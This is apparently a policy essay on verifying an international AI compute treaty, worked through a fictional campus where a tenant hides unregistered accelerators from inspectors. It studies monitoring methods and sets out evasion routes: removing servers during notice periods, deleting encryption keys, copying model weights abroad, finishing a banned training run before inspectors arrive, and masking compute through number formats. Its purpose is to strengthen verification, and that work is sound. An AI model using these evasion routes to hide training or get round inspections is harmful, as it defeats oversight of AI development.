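N is the number of accelerators, P is the site's power, and p is the power per accelerator, including its share of the server's power. Dividing P by the PUE removes cooling and other losses.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a study of how electricity data could reveal hidden AI clusters, lists a common Nvidia server, the DGX B200, as having eight accelerators and a rating of about 14.3 kW, or about 1.8 kW per accelerator. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for IT equipment outside the servers, for a total of about 2 kW. Westmoor's eight halls need 1,000 MW at a PUE of 1.25, so 800 MW reaches the IT equipment, enough for 400,000 accelerators.

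The answer depends on the type of chip. An older server with eight H100s has a rating of 10.2 kW, so the same 800 MW could run about 550,000 H100s. They would do less work than the B200s, because eight B200s have roughly the computing capacity of 18 H100s. Newer chips also let a campus's computing capacity grow faster than its power supply. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 237 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. It projects 395 MW and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s for the third quarter of 2028, so power would rise by two-thirds while computing capacity more than quadrupled.

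Ruritania's chip register gives the type of chip, so the inspecting body can use the power figure to check the number. If the register listed only 250,000 B200s for the eight halls, the power figure would leave room for another 150,000. Partly empty halls are common on a new campus, but the inspecting body would have a reason to look at them.

Calder's hall has 16 MW of IT power and needs 20 MW with cooling, about 2 percent of the campus total. It could hold 8,000 accelerators at 2 kW each, or about 18,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody would notice them in the site's total power use, because the eight large halls would use another 20 MW if their PUE rose from 1.25 to 1.275 in a warm week.

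A better meter would help only to a limited extent. Parshall gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 percent as common accuracy classes for meters that utilities use to bill between regional grids. An error of 0.5 percent on 1,020 MW is about 5 MW, enough to run and cool 2,000 accelerators. An equally accurate meter on Calder's hall alone would have an error of 100 kW, enough for about 40 accelerators. If a building's entry includes its own power figure, the inspecting body can see where to ask for that meter.

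Meters at different levels can also be used to check one another. The readings for all the buildings on a campus should add up to the substation reading, apart from small losses, so a persistent gap suggests that power is going somewhere undeclared. On the California Institute of Technology campus, Parshall found that two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02 percent of the load, 25 times better than their rated accuracy. Parshall suggests that this method could limit how much computing an operator can hide at a declared site, but leaves the details for future work.

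If Calder used exactly the declared 16 MW to run accelerators instead of ordinary servers, even perfect meters would not detect the switch. The declared use is more helpful here, because "engineering simulations" is a specific claim about one building that someone can check by visiting and seeing what kind of servers are there.

### Estimates from outside the fence

All of these calculations start from Ruritania's own figures. An inspecting body would also want independent figures, which outside analysts already produce for real campuses.

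Epoch AI first checks satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. It then identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures features such as the number and diameter of their fans. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into a cooling capacity for each unit. Analysts multiply this capacity by the number of units and make a small allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power. They multiply that by a peak PUE to get the power of the whole site.

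For one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model gave a total capacity of 210.5 MW. Applying the standard conversion to the cooling-water flow listed in a permit document gives almost exactly the same result.

Permits also show how much backup power a site has, because backup generators usually need an air quality permit and the application lists their number and size. Company statements sometimes give the number of chips. Epoch AI compared six conflicting figures for total power per building at Abilene and settled on 147 MW.

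The model's errors have been smaller than the factor of two that product specifications would allow. In two cases Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on this reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Overall, it estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

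Suppose Epoch AI estimated 800 MW for Westmoor's large halls. The true figure would be between about 570 and 1,120 MW in four cases out of five. That is precise enough to catch a government that declares 400 MW, but Calder's 16 MW is far too small to detect this way. The choice of PUE also makes a big difference. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. For Westmoor, a PUE of 1.4 would give a site power of 1,120 MW instead of the declared 1,000 MW, a discrepancy six times the size of Calder's hall.

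An outside figure may also cover a different set of buildings. Epoch AI treats nearby buildings (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart) as one data center if they share a hardware owner or facility operator. It counts only AI chips, so if Calder really had ordinary servers, Epoch AI would leave them out of its estimate of Westmoor's computing capacity. An analyst estimating power from the substation, however, would include the servers' power.

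Coverage is another limit. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database included 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. It notes that many data centers below 100 MW could together account for significant capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. Calder's 20 MW hall would be visible, but an analyst might mistake it for one of Westmoor's older buildings.

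An inspecting body could buy a second estimate, for example from the research firm SemiAnalysis. FAS mentions that the firm sells companies a model of data centers that also relies on satellite images. But because the model is private, Ruritania could reasonably refuse to answer an accusation based on it unless the inspecting body explained where the numbers came from.

### Four new chillers

Analysts can measure a change at a building more reliably than its absolute capacity, because an error in judging a chiller's size affects the before and after images equally.

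Ruritania declared 19 MW of cooling at Calder's hall at the end of 2027, when satellite images showed eight chillers behind it. Suppose that an image from 3 March 2028 shows twelve. If they are all the same model, cooling capacity has risen by half, to 28.5 MW. At the old ratio of cooling to IT power, that would be enough for 24 MW of IT power, compared with the 16 MW declared for the hall.

The explanation could be ordinary, such as a tenant buying spares before the summer, so the inspecting body follows nuclear practice and asks before it visits. On 6 March it writes to Ruritania to ask what the new chillers are for and what kind of chips Calder uses.

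Ruritania replies on 20 March that the chillers are spares and that Calder's servers include "some graphics processors". The answer about the chillers is plausible. The answer about the servers adds to the concern, because the chip register lists no chips in that building and the hall has room for far more than the 16-chip limit.

The inspecting body could next ask for the hall's electricity records. Parshall reports that about 85 percent of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters that record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour. Suppose Westmoor has similar meters, and they show a steady 14 MW of IT load before and after the new chillers arrived. That would support the claim that the chillers are spares. But a steady load doesn't distinguish graphics processors from ordinary servers, which also run day and night, so inspectors would still have to visit the hall to check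 for them.

### Two hours, 24 hours or a vote

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would use on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections of suspected sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, though they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

If an AI agreement copied the nuclear rule, Ruritania would get two hours' notice when inspectors were already on the campus and 24 hours otherwise. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would always be present at declared facilities, so Westmoor would normally get two hours' notice.

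But the draft does not contain the nuclear rule. The resident inspectors can presumably visit Calder's hall if it belongs to the declared facility, but otherwise they need a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues would require the treaty's Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and the host would then have 24 hours to grant access. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block a challenge inspection of its own data centers. Ruritania could not block one, but it would have to approve the members of the team. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

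The site boundary therefore matters even more than in the nuclear case. If Calder's hall is outside it, two rival governments have to agree before inspectors can enter the hall.

On 27 March 2028, a team is checking serial numbers in hall H3. At 10 a.m. it gives Westmoor Compute written notice that it wants to see Calder's hall because of the unregistered graphics processors. If Calder's hall is inside the boundary and the two-hour rule applies, the team has a right to enter by noon.

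### Inside Calder's hall

Two inspectors leave H3 immediately and stand where they can see the doors and loading bay of Calder's hall. The agreement would have to explicitly give them this right. Scher and colleagues include a similar right for challenge inspections, under which officials may watch the site during the 24-hour wait and inspect people and vehicles that leave it.

Westmoor Compute proposes a route for the others along the perimeter road that avoids H7 and H8, where several cloud customers have equipment. The inspectors have no questions about those halls, so they accept. They want to see the electrical room first, because the load can change within seconds. They then plan to walk through every room, count the ones with servers, and finish where the fiber cables leave the building.

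*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how someone might hide accelerators at a declared data center and how inspectors could respond. The table applies those ideas to Calder's hall.

| Hiding place | What inspectors can do |
|---|---|
| Among the declared servers | Count chips and check the identifiers of a sample |
| In a room declared to have no chips, such as a store | Look inside, use equipment that detects chips, or install a camera |
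| In a secret room | Compare the building with its declared design, and check satellite images for undeclared construction |
| In a room they have already seen or will not visit | Watch the exits and inspect whatever leaves |

The building description in the campus declaration supports the second and third of these checks, but it needs more detail. Ruritania's entry lists one floor of 7,000 square meters and does not give the number of rooms. Inspectors would need to see a floor plan on site, which Westmoor Compute could show them and take back afterwards.

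Say that the hall has 800 racks with closed doors. Opening all of them would take more than a day at two minutes each, so the inspectors pick racks at random. If M of the N racks contain accelerators, the number they need to open for a probability q of finding at least one is approximately

n = log(1 − q) / log(1 − M/N)

This is a simplified version of a formula that Baker uses for checking chips. If 30 racks contain accelerators, inspectors who open about 60 racks, which takes two hours, have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that does. If only three do, the inspectors would have to open more than half of the racks for the same chance. Sampling therefore works well for detecting a large hidden cluster but is slow for detecting one near the 16-chip limit.

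Rack power readings could save inspectors time. A rack of four eight-chip B200 servers can draw about 57 kW, whereas the ordinary racks in this hall average about 16 kW. Inspectors might be able to use a display at the end of each row to go straight to the racks drawing the most power.

They find 30 racks of four such servers each, with a total of 960 accelerators. The accelerators and other IT equipment draw about 2 MW at full load, which is an eighth of the hall's IT power and less than 0.3 percent of the campus's. The accelerators have the computing capacity of about 2,160 H100s, 135 times the limit. Calder's manager explains that the company uses them to simulate air flow around aircraft and nobody thought of them as AI chips.

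Calder asked for managed access, so its staff have switched off the screens and covered the labels with customers' names. They have also hung cloth over the network cables at the back of some racks, because the pattern of connections would show a competitor how the company divides up its simulations. The inspectors can accept this if they can still count accelerators, read serial numbers and see where cables leave the hall.

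Inspections under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, offer a good precedent for such covers. According to Baker, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their design. Covering the serial numbers in Calder's hall would defeat the purpose of the inspection, much as covering the whole missile would have.

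### What could disappear before noon

The two-hour period might have given Calder time to hide something. How much depends on whether it wanted to hide machines or software.

A server with eight accelerators weighs well over 100 kilograms. Suppose two people need 15 minutes to shut one down, disconnect it and wheel it to the loading bay. If Calder can find ten such pairs, they can remove 40 servers an hour.

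| What Calder wants to hide | In two hours | In 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Three servers, more than the 16-chip limit | All of them, in about 15 minutes | All of them |
| The 120 servers in the example | 80 | All of them, in three hours |
| A hall full of accelerators, about 1,000 servers | 80 | 960 |
| New chillers or a thick fiber connection | Probably nothing, though staff can unplug a cable | Some of it, leaving visible traces |
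| Electrical load | All of it, in seconds or minutes | All of it |
| Model files, training code and logs on Calder's own machines | All of them | All of them |

The crew sizes and times are guesses, but the conclusion for a large hall is much the same even if they are wrong by a factor of two. Calder could not empty the hall in two hours but might be able to in 24. Inspectors at the loading bay would make even 24 hours less of a problem, because the servers would have to leave past them. Calder could still carry a few servers into another room, which is why Baker wants inspectors to watch exits within the building too.

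Removing machines also leaves evidence, such as empty racks, loose power cables and chillers with little heat to remove. Switching machines off leaves evidence in the meter readings. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip cluster with cooling draws about 26 kW. In data from the Caltech campus, after subtracting the loads that other meters recorded, a step of this size was five to seven times the typical background, even during the day. Switching off Calder's 120 servers would cause a drop of more than 2 MW. If the drop came at 10:05, five minutes after the notice, the inspectors would want to know why. Calder could disguise it by starting other work on its ordinary servers if it had enough spare ones.

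For software, it hardly matters whether inspectors give two hours' notice or 24. An operator that encrypts its disks can make a model unreadable in seconds by deleting the key. If it wants to keep the model, it can first send a copy elsewhere, which takes less than three minutes for a 2-terabyte file over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Unannounced visits would not solve this either, because inspectors need longer than that to walk from the gate to the server room.

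Nuclear inspectors can use environmental samples to detect past work. In Iran, they found uranium particles at places where the work had ended many years earlier. Inspectors at an AI campus would lack this advantage because a deleted model leaves no similar physical residue. Deleted files sometimes remain on a disk, but a careful operator can prevent that.

A banned training run can take less time than the notice period. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that. At the same efficiency, Calder's 960 accelerators would need between five and six days. If the same accelerators filled the whole hall, a run would take about 16 hours, so Calder could start one after receiving 24 hours' notice, finish it, copy the model abroad and delete everything before the inspectors came in.

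Evidence about software therefore has to exist before the notice arrives, in a form the operator cannot alter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checks. They would not capture traffic from an undeclared cluster, because nobody would have installed a device there. The proposal does not cover how to find such clusters, but a building declaration helps with that.

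### Tenants' secrets and the security of the campus

Calder might object that an inspector could see things in two hours that its rivals would pay well to know. The concern is greater for an AI company such as Orrery AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an advanced model's code and weights may become some of a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

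Proponents of inspections usually reply that inspectors can learn what they need without seeing code. Counting chips and reading serial numbers requires no connection to a server. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would go further and restrict data-center inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. That would protect most tenants, but it might also exempt Calder's hall unless the agreement counted the hall as part of a very large campus.

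Baker argues that states have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. IAEA inspectors and cameras have worked near secret centrifuge designs. Baker also cites a 1998 report in which the IAEA found no substantiated case of the agency disclosing safeguards information since 1970. The report is old and the agency was judging its own record, but it at least suggests that leaks are not inevitable.

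Part of this comparison is weak because someone who steals a model's weights has the model, while a foreign engineer helped by a photograph of a centrifuge must still build thousands of them. An inspector who attached a small device to the network could also do more damage than one who memorized the shape of a missile, so Westmoor Compute would be right to search inspectors' equipment and provide escorts. Hosts have taken both precautions during IAEA inspections and under arms control treaties.

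*Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects states to trust inspectors from a third party more easily than inspectors from a rival government, but notes that a third party would take longer to set up and lack a major power's intelligence services. It suggests intermediate arrangements, such as a national office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. If inspectors did eventually need to examine code, an AI system could do it for them, and the operator could wipe its memory afterwards.

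MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, requires inspectors on challenge inspections to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But it also requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including declarations and inspection results. Ruritania would have to assume that its map of Westmoor and the serial numbers from Calder's hall would reach both governments. It might accept this so that the two governments can verify the agreement for themselves, but it would have a strong reason to leave out of its declaration anything it did not have to include.

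A detailed map could also help an attacker by showing which chillers serve which halls, where the fiber routes leave the campus, and which doors the guards watch. Baker's answer about disclosed locations does not fully address this risk, because a saboteur gains less from knowing where a missile base is than from knowing which cable to cut.

As with network plans, the operator could keep these details on the campus, where inspectors could read them but not copy them. The inspecting body might then have to fly in a team just to consult a drawing, but one stolen file would not contain the weak points of every large data center in the world. The operator could leave guard positions off the plans because inspectors don't need to know them.

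### What the accelerators were doing

After the visit, the inspecting body knows that Calder had 960 unregistered accelerators but not whether Calder used them for air flow, as the manager said, or to train a model above the treaty's limit. Both uses would involve the same chips in the same racks and can draw the same power. Registering the chips would correct the declaration but would not show how Calder had used them.

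A fuller building entry would not answer it either. Even if Ruritania listed every accelerator and cable and the correct tenant, the inspecting body would still know only where computing could happen. A nuclear building description has a similar limit, but some of the equipment it lists is more revealing, because a centrifuge cascade has few uses, while an accelerator can run almost any large calculation.

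More detailed power readings can help a little. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector for the regular pattern of AI training in a data center's power meter readings, and considers how much an operator would have to sacrifice to hide it. Such a detector could give inspectors a reason to doubt the story about aircraft, although other loads can produce a similar pattern.

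Power is a poor guide to how much computing took place, because the energy per operation depends on the numbers the chip multiplies, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much work an operator that actively tries to cheat could hide. In the worst case, a perfect meter could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 percent of everything the machine could have done in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster format. It falls to about 6 percent under the tightest restrictions the paper considers, which include letting inspectors repeat the declared work.

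Rerunning some of Calder's simulations is probably the most direct way to test its explanation. Calder could hand over the inputs, and a data center that both sides trust could run the simulations again and compare the results. Matching results would show that those calculations were genuine. To rule out secret training, Calder would also have to account for most of the time its accelerators were running, using records that it could not have fabricated at the last minute.

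The inspecting body could also talk to people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes interviews and whistleblower programs as closer to ready than most of the technical methods, though their success depends on how many people know the truth and how well those people can lie about it. About a dozen engineers might know what ran on Calder's 120 servers, and the building entry at least names the company that employs those engineers.
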